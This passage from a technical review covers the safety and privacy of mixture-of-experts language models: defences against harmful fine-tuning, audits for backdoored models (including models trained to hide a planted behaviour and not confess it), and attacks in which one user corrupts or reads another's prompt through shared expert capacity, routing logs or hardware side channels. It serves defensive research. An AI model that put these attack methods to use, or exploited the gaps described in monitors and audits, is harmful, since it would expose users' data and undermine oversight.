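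SafeMoE pauses fine-tuning at intervals, by default once per pass through the data. Each time, it trains the model to bring its routing on 100 harmful instructions back towards the original model's. The table gives the harmfulness score, the percentage of answers that a classifier labelled unsafe when the model was given a separate set of harmful prompts. It also gives the lowest score among four existing defences.

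| Model and fine-tuning task | Original model | Harmful fine-tuning | Best of four other defences | SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summaries | 0 | 62 | 13 | 5 |
| OLMoE, database queries | 0 | 64 | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, summaries | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, database queries | 3 | 37 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, summaries | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, database queries | 0 | 72 | 21 | 4 |

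SafeMoE had the lowest harmfulness score in every case, lowered task performance by at most one point, and added about 2% to the training time in a test on OLMoE. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned five larger models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Scout, on 500 purely harmful examples. SafeMoE reduced their harmfulness scores from between 67 and 84 to between 2 and 8. On a second set of harmful prompts, it reduced OLMoE's score from 79.7 to 6.3.

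These results show that the defence works against the attacks in the study, but they do not establish whether routing caused the harm. In most of the experiments, Kim and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention weights. For OLMoE, these amounted to about a million parameters, or 0.015% of the model. The router matrices did not change, and routing drifted because the attention layers passed them different hidden states.

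SafeMoE may therefore work in either of two ways. It may send harmful prompts back to the experts that the original model relied on to refuse them. Or moving the routing back toward the original model's may also move the hidden states back, so that the whole network behaves more as it did before. One could test this by forcing a harmfully fine-tuned model to use the original model's expert selections and gate weights on harmful prompts. If it started refusing again, the change in routing would be a cause of the harm. If it did not, the routing drift would be mainly a symptom.

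Some evidence supports the first explanation. When Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights, including the experts, the score rose to 58, and SafeMoE reduced it to 2 by constraining only the routing. But the hidden states could also return towards their original values in this experiment, so the result is not conclusive.

The defence has to run during fine-tuning, so it suits a company that offers fine-tuning as a service but doesn't help one that downloads an already fine-tuned model. The downloading company can still calculate the drift if it has the original model.

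### Whether drift separates harmful from benign fine-tuning

Benign fine-tuning also causes drift, so drift alone is not a reliable sign of harmful fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues report a strong correlation between drift and harmfulness, but they measured both repeatedly during training, and two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Their benign and harmful versions were also trained on different tasks, so part of the difference in drift may come from the subject matter. A closer control would keep the 5,000 dialogue summaries and replace the 500 harmful examples with 500 harmless ones.

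Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary specialism also changes its routing. In *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) fine-tuned Mixtral on programming exercises and OLMoE on medical guidelines, with the routers frozen, and compared how often each expert was active before and after. Routing changed most when they trained the attention layers, with or without the experts, and these changes were concentrated near the beginning and end of the network. It changed least when they trained only the experts.

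A developer can also retrain experts with the router frozen, so unchanged routing does not clear a model.

Routing drift may even accompany an improvement in safety. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a training method designed to prevent "routing-based shortcut solutions", in which safety training works by changing the routing. A model trained through such a shortcut would show drift on harmful prompts and refuse more of them.

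No one has measured a false-positive rate for drift as a test of whole checkpoints. The closest evidence is BadMoE's checkpoint audit, where routing divergence did no better than guessing. That audit used ordinary prompts, however, and drift on harmful prompts might do better.

To test whether routing drift can reveal harmful fine-tuning, a researcher could fine-tune many copies of one model on different tasks for the same number of steps, using harmful examples in half the copies and harmless substitutes in the rest. They could then set a drift threshold on some tasks and apply it to the others. They should also measure drift on harmless prompts. If routing changes as much on requests for recipes as on requests for weapons, the drift reflects fine-tuning in general, not a change specific to safety.

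An auditor can check for a plain loss of refusals more simply by giving the model harmful prompts and reading the answers. OLMoE's jump from 0 to 62% unsafe answers would be obvious without any routing data. Drift is quicker to calculate, because the model only has to process each prompt and nobody has to judge an answer. It could help a fine-tuning service decide which of thousands of customer models to test first, but someone still needs to test them.

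### Methods that do not use routing

Other methods do not assume that a hidden objective sits in distinct experts. In one of them, activation-matched fine-tuning, the auditor takes a clean public model related to the suspect model and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 harmless prompts. The clean model learns the suspect model's everyday computation but almost nothing about a behaviour that stays inactive on those prompts. The auditor then runs other prompts, grouped by subject, through both models and looks for groups where the hidden states still differ.

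In tests with planted behaviours, prompts close to the hidden condition often stood out even when they did not set off the behaviour. This makes the premise about test inputs easier to satisfy, because a prompt only has to come near the condition. A fine-tuned model with no planted behaviour gave smaller disagreements, and the prompts at the top of its ranking had no clear common theme. The method misses a hidden behaviour if the clean model shares it, because the two models then agree. With hidden states from the last token of the prompt, it may also miss a behaviour that begins late in an answer.

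Weight-difference monitoring subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and splits the difference into a few main directions. As the suspect model runs, a monitor measures how closely each token's hidden state aligns with these directions and flags values outside the usual range. The method needs no example of the trigger, but it can flag a hidden behaviour only when an input triggers it. Its developers report that, in simulated traffic, it caught the first use of a backdoor every time in most of the models they tested, with about 1% false positives.

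Neither method appears to have a published test on an MoE model, and the developers of activation-matched fine-tuning list this as an open question. Weight-difference monitoring would need some adaptation because it examines the matrix that produces each feed-forward network's output. A dense model with 48 layers has 48 such matrices, but Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, one for each expert, so the same thresholds would produce more false alarms by chance.

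An earlier approach, from Anthropic in 2024, used linear probes on hidden states to catch sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. The probes learn from generic pairs of honest and deceptive statements, so the auditor does not need to know the trigger. But they can work only if the model represents its own misbehaviour in a similar way. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account of a contest to find planted behaviours, reports that harmless, unusual strings scored about as high on such a probe as real triggers. That comparison requires known triggers, so the contestants probably made it on the contest's small warm-up model, which is dense.

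### Audits of MoE models with planted behaviours

Blind audits, in which the investigators do not know what they are looking for, come closest to the real problem. The largest collection of models for this purpose, Anthropic's *AuditBench*, has no routers to examine because its models are dense. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. Anthropic repeated the suite on Qwen3-32B, which is also dense.

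Jane Street, a trading firm, ran a public contest to find behaviours it had planted in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters. Contestants could download the weights, send prompts and inspect internal activations. Two contestants independently found that the copies differed from the original only in their attention weights.

In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, one of the two contestants made no progress by comparing activations and turned to the weight differences on the last day. The changed directions in a few early attention layers of the first model aligned with certain characters. With help from another language model, the contestant worked out that the first model, when given only a starting grid, would simulate Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*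 reports that this matches the official answer.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reached a different conclusion about the same model. Its investigators magnified the weight changes until the model began to repeat a particular word, then searched for and found an input that made the unmagnified model do the same. Similar searches failed on the original DeepSeek-V3, and also when the investigators swapped the suspected words between the three models. The finding was probably a side effect of the fine-tuning, and the investigators themselves had doubts about it, although these sensible controls made it look genuine. Jane Street also listed as false positives other odd behaviours that contestants had found, such as unexpected German text from the third model.

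An auditor who knows neither the condition nor the behaviour has no official answer to check a discovery against. Even in the contest, the results for the other two models are uncertain. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claims to have solved all three, but the claim lacks independent confirmation.

No 2026 auditing exercise on an MoE model with planted objectives appears to report routing. The Jane Street models would suit a test of whether routing reveals planted behaviour. Their routers and experts are the same as in the original DeepSeek-V3, so any difference in routing must come from the altered attention layers, and Kim and colleagues showed that training attention alone can change routing. A researcher could give the first model and the original the same starting grids, other grid puzzles and ordinary prompts. If routing differed between the models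 only on the starting grids, an auditor could use that difference to find the planted behaviour, but not if routing differed about as much on every prompt.

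## Keeping users apart when they share expert capacity

One user can change another user's answer when their prompts compete for places in the same experts, even if the model has no backdoor or hidden objective. Researchers at Google DeepMind exploited this competition in two attacks, one that made a victim's answer wrong and one that recovered a victim's prompt. Both attacks needed laboratory conditions, and an operator can check how many of those conditions a real service meets.

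### How a shared limit connects users

Under expert-choice routing, each expert takes *K* tokens from the whole batch:

*K* = *B* × *L* × *γ* / *N*

A batch of *B* = 32 prompts with *L* = 40 tokens each contains 1,280 tokens. With *N* = 8 experts and a capacity factor of *γ* = 1, meaning each token goes to one expert on average, each expert processes *K* = 32 × 40 × 1 / 8 = 160 tokens. These are the 160 tokens in the batch that score highest for that expert, regardless of which user sent them.

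Suppose one user's token ranks 150th for an expert, high enough for the expert to process it. The user then sends the same prompt in a batch with different prompts, and 20 more of their tokens score above the user's token. It now ranks 170th, too low for the expert to process it, so the model may give a different answer. One long prompt can also change *K* for everyone in the batch, because *L* depends on the longest prompt.

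A capacity limit on top-k routing creates the same dependence if it covers the whole batch.

### Changing another user's answer

Hayes and colleagues gave the first demonstration, using Mixtral with top-k routing and an added limit of 38 tokens per expert. The victim asked for the sum of 1 and 1, in a prompt placed last in the batch, after seven from the attacker. Before the attack, the most likely next token was "2", at 25.9%, and the second most likely was "1", at about 20%.

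An automated random search then altered the attacker's prompts, guided only by the model's output scores. At first, one expert received 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's, which filled all 38 of its places. After about 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled every place. The victim's token was left out, later layers routed the prompt differently, and "1" became the most likely answer.

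The model was already unsure of the answer, so a small disturbance was enough to mislead it. Hayes and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral, which was not trained to follow instructions. A model that gave "2" a probability of 99% would probably be harder to mislead.

When the researchers batched the same seven prompts with two similar sums, the model got one wrong, and the probability of the right answer fell by less than two percentage points on each. In another experiment, the attacker could see inside the model and targeted a single expert, which had room for 20 tokens. The expert processed six of the victim's 12 tokens at first and none by the end of the attack. The experiment did not measure the effect on the model's answer.

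The attack succeeded at slack factors of 0.8 and 1.6 and failed at 2 and above. At a slack factor of 4, each expert has room for all 96 tokens in the batch, so it never drops any. In general, experts cannot drop tokens once the slack factor reaches the number of experts divided by the number selected per token. This threshold is 8/2 = 4 for Mixtral, but 128/4 = 32 for a model with the dimensions of Mistral Large 4.

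The attack also failed when the victim's prompt came first, and against each of four mitigations:

- removing the capacity limit;
- putting the prompts in random order;
- using a larger slack factor;
- selecting experts at random in proportion to their gate weights, instead of always taking the top *k*.

The only way to guarantee protection is to remove the capacity limit or make it large enough for the whole batch. The researchers also suggest running especially sensitive prompts twice, in different batch orders, and investigating any significant difference between the outputs.

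Hayes and colleagues say it is "unclear" whether such attacks threaten deployed models. A capacity limit as low as 38 would almost certainly harm answers to longer prompts even without an attacker. But they expect random search to be very inefficient, so its failure against a mitigation does not show that a stronger attack would fail.

### How a tie can reveal a prompt

Yona and colleagues used the competition for expert capacity to read another user's text. The attacker guesses the victim's next token and submits a prompt containing it. If the guess is right and the text before it also matches, the two tokens have the same representation and therefore the same router score. The attack works when an expert has room left for only one of them. The software then has to break the tie, and in this experiment it did so by position in the batch.

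| Guess compared with the victim's token | Attacker's prompt comes first | Victim's prompt comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Guess scores higher | Expert takes the guess | Expert takes the guess |
| Guess scores lower | Expert drops the guess | Expert drops the guess |
| Same token and same score | Expert takes the guess | Expert drops the guess |

(The paper's own table gives these outcomes for the victim's token, but they fit the guess, which is the token the attacker observes.)

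In these cases, the outcome depends on the order of the batch only if the guess is correct. The attacker sends the batch twice, once in each order, and checks whether the output for their own prompt changes. They never need to see the victim's answer. After confirming one token, they move on to the next. An attacker who already suspects the whole prompt can confirm it with two queries, so a message from a short list of possibilities is more exposed than free text.

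The victim's messages were the 1,000 most common English words, which the model processed one character at a time. The attack recovered 996 of the words in full and 4,833 of the 4,838 characters. It took about 100 queries to the target model per character on average.

These results depend on conditions that made the task much easier. Yona and colleagues tested only the first two layers of Mixtral, refitted with expert-choice routing. Besides having a local copy of the model and control of the batch, the attacker had to consider only 27 possible characters, and the longest word had 11. The researchers also rounded some internal values to five digits so that ties would occur. (The paper's main text gives these as the router weights, but its parameter list gives them as the attention outputs.)

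The attack needs far more queries in more realistic conditions. The number of queries is proportional to the vocabulary size, and Mixtral's full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is almost 1,200 times as large as the one in the experiment. The number is also proportional to the square of the message length, so a message ten times as long needs about 100 times as many queries.

The attacker must also use the local copy to work out which experts processed the guess. Two layers of eight experts allow 65,536 combinations, and each further layer multiplies that number by 256. The researchers used a shortcut to examine fewer combinations, but they still consider the attack "infeasible at present" against real systems. They expect improvements, such as using a language model to suggest likely guesses.

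The routing method is a further obstacle for an attacker. In expert-choice routing, each expert selects tokens by comparing them, but a chatbot writes one token at a time, so an expert cannot compare a token with later ones. For this reason, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, consider expert-choice routing unsuitable for such models. No later paper appears to have stolen a prompt through expert capacity.

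### What current software does

Neither attack works on a service that uses top-k routing and never drops a token ("dropless" serving), and many services appear to run this way. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2025) notes that MoE models often run dropless during inference. AWS's *Deep dive*, a guide to running MoE models on Amazon's AI chips, recommends dropless serving and lists gpt-oss and Llama 4 among the models that use it. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package*, the documentation for a training library, lists dropless processing as the default.

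However, these tools let the operator set a limit. *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Configuration*, a guide to Google's MaxText library, gives 1.0 to 1.25 as common values for the slack factor, and the example from AWS uses 1.25. Hayes and colleagues' attack succeeded at 1.6, so these values leave less spare capacity than the attacked model had. MaxText also has a separate buffer setting that, at 1.0, makes the software drop tokens unless the load is perfectly even.

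Whether a model drops tokens depends on the software as well as the weights. AWS lists DeepSeek-V3 as a model that drops tokens. Yet vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a guide to making outputs independent of the batch, includes DeepSeek-V3 among the models that passed its tests. The model could not pass reliably if other users' tokens could push a token out of an expert.

Operators have a reason to bring back capacity limits, which can make models faster. He and colleagues found that one expert in OLMoE received more than seven times the average load. The maximum is eight times, if every token chose the same eight of the 64 experts. Limiting capacity made OLMoE's MoE layers 30% faster and lowered performance by 0.9%. A variant that also lets tokens use spare capacity in other experts on the same processor made Mixtral's instruction-tuned version 1.85 times as fast, with slightly better average scores.

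The rule for dropping tokens made a large difference. Without a capacity limit, the model in the comparison averaged 64.0 over eight tests. With a slack factor of 1.5, it averaged 55.1 when full experts dropped the tokens that came last, but 63.1 when they dropped those with the lowest gate weights. Dropping by gate weight removes the advantage of being early in the batch, but it does not keep users apart, because one user's higher-scoring token can still push out another's.

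### Rounding differences and dropped tokens

Rounding can make an answer change with the batch, so such a change does not prove that users are competing for expert capacity. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran SGLang, a program for serving language models, with its standard settings. Changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems (2.5%).

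A single test can also mislead. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt in five batch contexts. The dense model Qwen3-8B produced two different answers, and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B produced four. When the researchers repeated the whole test five times, they found only one answer from the dense model and two from the MoE model.

Batch-invariant modes remove rounding differences by fixing the order in which the processor adds numbers. vLLM has a beta version, which the operator has to switch on. Its list of tested models includes DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-30B-A3B and both sizes of gpt-oss, but none of Mistral AI's MoE models. A company that installs Mistral Large 4 would therefore have to test the mode itself.

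The speed penalty varies widely. Xin and colleagues report that the existing modes in vLLM and SGLang take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings, while their own system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *CoRun* (2026), which proposes a scheduling method with less overhead, finds that batch-invariant calculation reduces the number of tokens a server processes per second by up to 74%.

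A batch-invariant mode does not protect users who share a capacity limit. Xin and colleagues assume that each output is mathematically a function of its own input alone, and a shared limit violates that assumption. Such a mode could even help an attacker who relies on ties, because two identical tokens with the same preceding text would be more likely to get exactly equal scores without the artificial rounding that Yona and colleagues used in their experiment. Nobody appears to have tested this.

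### An operator's check

An operator can find out whether users affect one another by answering four questions about the running service.

1. **Is there a capacity limit?** Look for a capacity factor, a buffer size and a dropping rule in the server's actual settings, since the model's description may not match them. Also record how many tokens each expert drops, because a limit may take effect only under heavy load. If the service uses top-k routing and has no limit, the other prompts in a batch can affect an answer only through rounding, unless the model itself mixes data between prompts.
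2. **Does the limit span users?** A limit can cover the whole batch, the tokens on one processor or a single prompt. He and colleagues apply theirs on each processor, so users whose prompts are on the same processor still compete. With expert-choice routing, the operator needs to know which tokens each expert compares.
3. **How does the software break ties?** Breaking them by position in the batch creates the condition that Yona and colleagues exploited. They relied on a sorting function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. It handled ties predictably for long lists on graphics processors, but not on ordinary processors. The formula given by He and colleagues keeps every token whose score equals the cut-off, so order would not matter if the software followed it exactly.
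4. **Does the output change when the other prompts change?** Run a set of test prompts alone, then repeatedly alongside different prompts and in different orders. Include some batches of very similar prompts, which tend to load the same experts and force them to drop tokens. If possible, use a batch-invariant mode with the same capacity settings, so that rounding cannot explain a difference. Otherwise, find the first layer where the outputs differ. Rounding initially changes only the last digits, whereas a dropped token loses an expert's entire contribution at once.

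The fourth check can reveal a dependence but cannot rule one out, because the operator can try only a tiny fraction of possible batches. Settings that look safe in small tests may also change under load, as in the *Capacity Overflow* backdoor.

### Proving that a model keeps prompts separate

Users can also affect one another through operations that have nothing to do with experts. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a supplier adds operations to the model's architecture. When the attacker's prompt contains a trigger, these operations move data between prompts in the same batch. The attacker can then receive another user's answer, replace it or steer the model.

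In one version, steering made the model repeat the victim's question in its answer. Küchler and colleagues tried this on three dense models with two to eight billion parameters. With the best settings for each model, the attack succeeded in 93%, 100% and 99% of tests, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models. The attacker does not need to control the order of the batch, but cannot easily choose a particular victim.

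This attack needs no capacity limit, so dropless serving does not stop it. Küchler and colleagues instead built a tool that examines the model's operations before anyone uses the model. The tool gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation. If an operation adds a value from user 1 to one from user 2, the result carries both labels. The tool keeps only the lowest and highest label for each value, which is enough to tell whether more than one user influenced it. If each output depends on only one user, the tool proves that the model keeps the prompts separate.

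The tool proved separation for 361 of 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a public repository, and found leakage in 269. It could do neither for the other 1,050 because it needs fixed data sizes and a rule for every operation in the model.

All the leaks came from dynamic quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision and chooses the scale while the model runs. The affected files calculated the smallest and largest values over the whole batch, so an extreme value from one user changed the rounding for everyone in the batch. The researchers think this unintended leakage may be difficult to exploit.

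Even the most complex models took under 30 minutes to check, but each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so a backdoor could still activate at other sizes. The proofs also depend on the surrounding server software working correctly. The tool may not suit many dropless MoE models, because the number of tokens per expert varies from batch to batch.

### Choosing a defence

Dropless top-k serving is the most direct defence, and an operator can often choose it without retraining the model. Its overhead is greatest on hardware where the size of each calculation must be fixed in advance. AWS gives an example with 1,000 tokens, eight experts, two experts per token and blocks of 256 places. An even load would fill eight blocks, but the software must reserve 15 to handle any distribution, which is 87.5% more. The relative overhead is much lower in large batches. With 100,000 tokens, the software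 must reserve 789 blocks instead of 784, less than 1% more.

If the operator needs a limit, the software can apply it separately to each prompt. In the example with 32 prompts of 40 tokens, each expert would take five tokens from every prompt, or 160 in total. The experts' load stays the same, but a prompt with many tokens suited to one expert can no longer use places that other prompts leave unused. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) uses a related method, in which only tokens of the same text compete. It warns that selecting experts across users "risks information leakage". The method performed better than the alternatives in the paper's tests on fine-tuned versions of OLMoE.

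A smaller pool of tokens can reduce quality in expert-choice routing. When Sun and colleagues trained models with 575 million parameters, pools of about 2,000 tokens gave a score of 17.91 on a collection of language tests, compared with 19.94 for pools of about 512,000. Part of the gap may come from the evaluation, which replaced expert-choice routing with fixed cut-offs. Separate selection also fails while a model writes its answer, because each prompt then contributes only one new token at a time, so there are no other tokens from that prompt to rank it against.

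Sun and colleagues propose threshold routing, which uses these cut-offs throughout. Each expert has a score threshold, estimated during training, and accepts every token that scores above it. If the threshold is 0.60, the expert accepts a token with a score of 0.61 whatever else is in the batch. A model with 2.4 billion parameters had a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 2.620 with threshold routing, 2.621 with expert-choice routing and 2.687 with top-k routing.

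The drawback of threshold routing is that an expert's load varies, so the operator must keep spare capacity. Sun and colleagues capped each expert's load with a capacity factor in their experiments to avoid running out of memory. If an operator kept such a cap in service, users would compete again whenever an expert reached it. Threshold routing is also mainly a choice for developers. It can replace expert-choice routing without retraining if the experts chose from large pools of tokens during training, but Sun and colleagues do not show that it can replace top-k routing without retraining.

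Randomness is easier to add but gives weaker protection. A random batch order makes it harder to keep a victim's prompt last, but an attacker using the tie attack could repeat the query. The outcome would vary with the order only if the guess was correct, in which case ten repeats would show both possible outcomes 99.8% of the time. Varying the expert capacity is harder to overcome by repetition, because wrong guesses would then also give changing results.

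Yona and colleagues recommend independence between users as the crucial first step and suggest adding randomness to disrupt the attack further. Random capacity or random expert selection would make ordinary answers less reproducible. Hayes and colleagues confirmed that random selection stopped their attack but did not report how it affected the quality of answers. Randomness would also make routing vary between runs of the same prompt, so an auditor would find unusual routing harder to recognise.

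A larger slack factor reduces the number of dropped tokens, but an operator cannot rely on the value of 2 that stopped the attack on Mixtral. In OLMoE, He and colleagues found that ordinary test questions gave one expert more than seven times the average load. With a slack factor of 2, that expert would have dropped most of its tokens.

Even if users' answers are completely independent of each other, one user can still slow the service for others by overloading a processor. An observer may also learn about a prompt from routing logs or from the hardware, as *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) and *MoEcho* (2025) describe.

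## Protecting routing records, which can reveal the text

An operator who audits routing has to record it, and those records can reveal what users wrote. Yona and colleagues needed control over the batch to recover a prompt through competition for expert capacity. Someone who obtains a routing trace can try to recover the prompt offline, without controlling the batch.

### Why a list of experts can identify a word

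A router that selects 8 of 64 experts can make about 4.4 billion different selections, so the record of one selection can carry up to 32 bits of information. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 takes less than 16 bits. The record from a single layer can therefore hold twice the information needed to identify a token, and a model has many layers.

This count is an upper bound on the information a trace can carry. Routers use some combinations of experts far more than others, layers partly repeat the same information, and a selection also reflects the surrounding text. For gpt-oss-20b, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, the bound is 363 bits per token. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp measured how often each combination occurred and lowered the bound to 206 bits. This figure still counts information shared by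 several layers more than once. Identifying a token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits.

The trace helps an attacker only if routing depends strongly on the token. *OpenMoE* (2024) reports that its model routed most tokens in much the same way regardless of context, which helps explain why the attacks below work.

### Rebuilding text from a trace

Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on web text cut into passages of 32 tokens. For each token, they recorded which four experts the router selected at every layer, but not the experts' scores or ranking. They then trained two networks to turn these records back into text and tested them on passages not used in training.

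The first, a small network that decodes each token separately, recovered 63.1% of tokens. The second, a sequence model trained on 100 million tokens, decodes the whole passage at once, so it can use the likely wording around each token. It recovered 91.2% of tokens, and the right token was among its ten best guesses 94.8% of the time.

At 91.2% token accuracy, a reconstructed 32-token passage contains about three wrong tokens on average, so a reader would usually understand it. Exact strings are harder to recover. If errors were independent and equally likely at every token, a ten-token password would be recovered without errors about 40% of the time.

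The attacker needs the trace, the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and many examples of known text with matching traces, which are easy to produce if the weights are open. Nuriyev and Kulp trained and tested their decoder on traces from the same model, so they do not show how well a decoder would work on a fine-tuned or different model. They also did not measure how recovery changes for passages of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

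They simulated an imperfect record by replacing some selections with random experts. Accuracy fell as they replaced more, but they could still recover some of the text. This is plausible because a trace can carry much more information than is needed to identify a token.

An attacker might see only some of the layers, for example by controlling one of several machines that run the model. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test recovery from fewer than 24 layers. They found that the first seven layers share a lot of information, so an attacker missing one or two of those might still recover almost as much of the text.

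A related attack suggests that a partial record can be enough to reconstruct text. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) studied software that saves computation by skipping inactive neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward network. From the on/off states of 100 first-layer neurons, they reconstructed prompts and answers with a score above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of two texts matches and has a maximum of 1. This does not show that one router layer would be enough, because 100 on/off states can carry up to 100 bits, while one router layer in gpt-oss-20b can carry only about 15.

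### Inferring the routing from the hardware

An attacker may not need the operator's records. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues inferred expert activity from side channels, the indirect traces that a program leaves in shared hardware. They used four kinds:

- the use of cache memory on an ordinary processor (CPU);
- the use of main memory by a program on a CPU;
- activity counters on a graphics processor (GPU);
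- the GPU's cache of memory addresses.

The first and third show how many tokens each expert processed while the model read the prompt. The other two show which experts were active for each token of the answer.

The main target was DeepSeek-V2-Lite, running on an AMD Ryzen Threadripper Pro CPU or an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. The attacker first ran the model on known text to learn how routing relates to content. They then needed a program on the victim's machine that shared a model library with the victim's program. For the CPU attacks, the attacker's program had to run on the same processor core as the victim's. For the GPU attacks, Ding and colleagues assumed the attacker had access to the performance counters, which did not require administrator rights.

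| What the attacker recovered | From true routing records | From CPU side channels | From GPU side channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private details in a templated medical prompt | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Tokens of the model's answer | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |

The figures for medical prompts come from an easy case, in which each prompt was a short, fixed template with the patient's details filled in. When the prompts were free text of about 50 tokens, even an attacker with the true counts of tokens per expert identified the right illness only 56.5% of the time, compared with the 0.9% expected from guessing among the 116 illnesses. For TinyMixtral, which has four experts per layer, the attacker identified the illness in under 10% of free-text prompts.

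The attack also depended on suitable training examples. The attacker recovered 93.6% of the tokens in general answers after training on similar text, but 67.8% after training only on medical text. Other users' activity also interfered with the attack. With three other copies of the model running on the machine, the share of active experts the attacker identified fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU.

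Ding and colleagues note that their attacks require the software to run experts one after another. Some serving software instead combines the selected experts into a fixed sequence of operations, which should hide much of the difference between them. A server that batches several users' prompts would also mix their token counts. The researchers tested models on a single device and left models spread across several GPUs for future work. An operator of a model as large as Mistral Large 4 therefore cannot assume the same success rates.

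Ding and colleagues reported the weakness to the open-source community, including Hugging Face, and the hardware vulnerabilities to manufacturers, including NVIDIA. Blocking the performance counters leaves other channels open. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) timed their own program on the same GPU as an AI agent and identified which of two known approval settings the agent was using, with a balanced accuracy of about 94%. Their measurements roughly tripled the agent's typical response time, which an operator might notice. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes another timing channel, tested on a small model with two experts, that can reveal which expert was chosen.

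### How much a prompt-level average reveals

One compromise is to store only how many tokens each expert processed over a whole prompt. This discards the order of the tokens and makes the text much harder to rebuild.

Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of the compromise in *ROUTESCAN*. They used GPU activity counts for each expert, the same kind of data that *MoEcho* exploited, to flag harmful prompts without showing the auditor any text. They trained the detector on several collections of harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless rewrite, then tested it on a collection not used in training. Across 32 combinations of model, GPU and test collection, the AUROC ranged from 0.92 to above 0.99.

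Averaged routing records are therefore still useful for auditing inputs. The result also shows that a trained detector can use routing differences between matched prompts, even though Zhang and colleagues found those differences to be small. But Lv and colleagues made the harmless versions by replacing malicious words with safe ones, so the detector may partly be responding to vocabulary.

The alarm threshold also transferred poorly to new prompt collections. If each test had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, as the pairing suggests, the reported accuracy and F1 scores imply false-positive rates from under 1% to about 22%. An operator would have to set the threshold on their own traffic.

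Lv and colleagues then tried to recover private information from the same counts, using synthetic medical prompts. The reconstructed text shared little with the original (a token F1 of 0.16), and the attack recovered no exact sensitive details. Simple classifiers did better at recognising broad attributes. They distinguished cancer-related prompts from others with an AUROC of 0.73, and 0.75 in a stricter test that held out whole groups of prompts. For severe illness, the AUROC was 0.77 but fell to 0.45 in the stricter test, which is no better than guessing.

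These results are compatible with *MoEcho*, where similar counts often identified the illness, because the tasks differ. Ding and colleagues' attacker chose from a list of 116 illnesses, whereas rebuilding a prompt means finding names, dates and numbers among an enormous number of possibilities. Prompt-level counts protect exact wording much better than they protect a fact that has only a few possible values. The subject of a request is also easy to infer. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that a simple classifier identified task categories from prompt-level routing summaries with high accuracy.

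Averages can also reveal information about people who never used the service. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell that a particular text was in a model's fine-tuning data. The attacker had the text, the fine-tuned model's output probabilities, its average routing for that text and the public model it was based on. The attacker also fine-tuned copies of the public model on similar data to learn what training examples look like.

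At a false-positive rate of 1%, output probabilities alone were enough to identify 67% to 94% of the training examples, depending on the model and subject. Adding average routing raised this by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. The outputs therefore leaked more than the routing did, but publishing routing statistics makes the leak worse. Freezing the router during fine-tuning did not help, because training the other layers still changed the router's inputs.

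Adding noise to the statistics reduced the leak only by making them less accurate. In one test with moderate noise, the gain from routing fell from 8.4 to 5.6 percentage points, and the correlation between the noisy and true statistics fell to 0.92. Stronger noise cut the gain to 1.6 points and the correlation to 0.59. At that level, an auditor would miss many small routing differences.

### Storing and sharing records

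A full routing trace needs the same access rules and encryption as the prompt and answer it came from, and the operator should delete all three at the same time. Removing the text and the user's name from a log does not make it anonymous if the trace remains. Router logits need at least as much protection as the trace, because anyone who has them can work out which experts the router selected. Renumbering the experts offers limited protection, since an attacker may be able to match them by how often the router uses each one.

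The operator can choose how much detail to keep:

| Record kept | What it can reveal | What an audit loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace or router logits | Most of the text | Little, until the operator deletes the record |
| Expert counts for each prompt | Subject, some private facts, evidence of fine-tuning data | Brief changes and their position in the text |
| Expert counts pooled over many prompts | The mix of subjects and languages in the traffic | The ability to judge a single prompt |
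| A detector's score for each prompt | Whether the detector found the prompt suspicious | The ability to search old traffic with a new detector |

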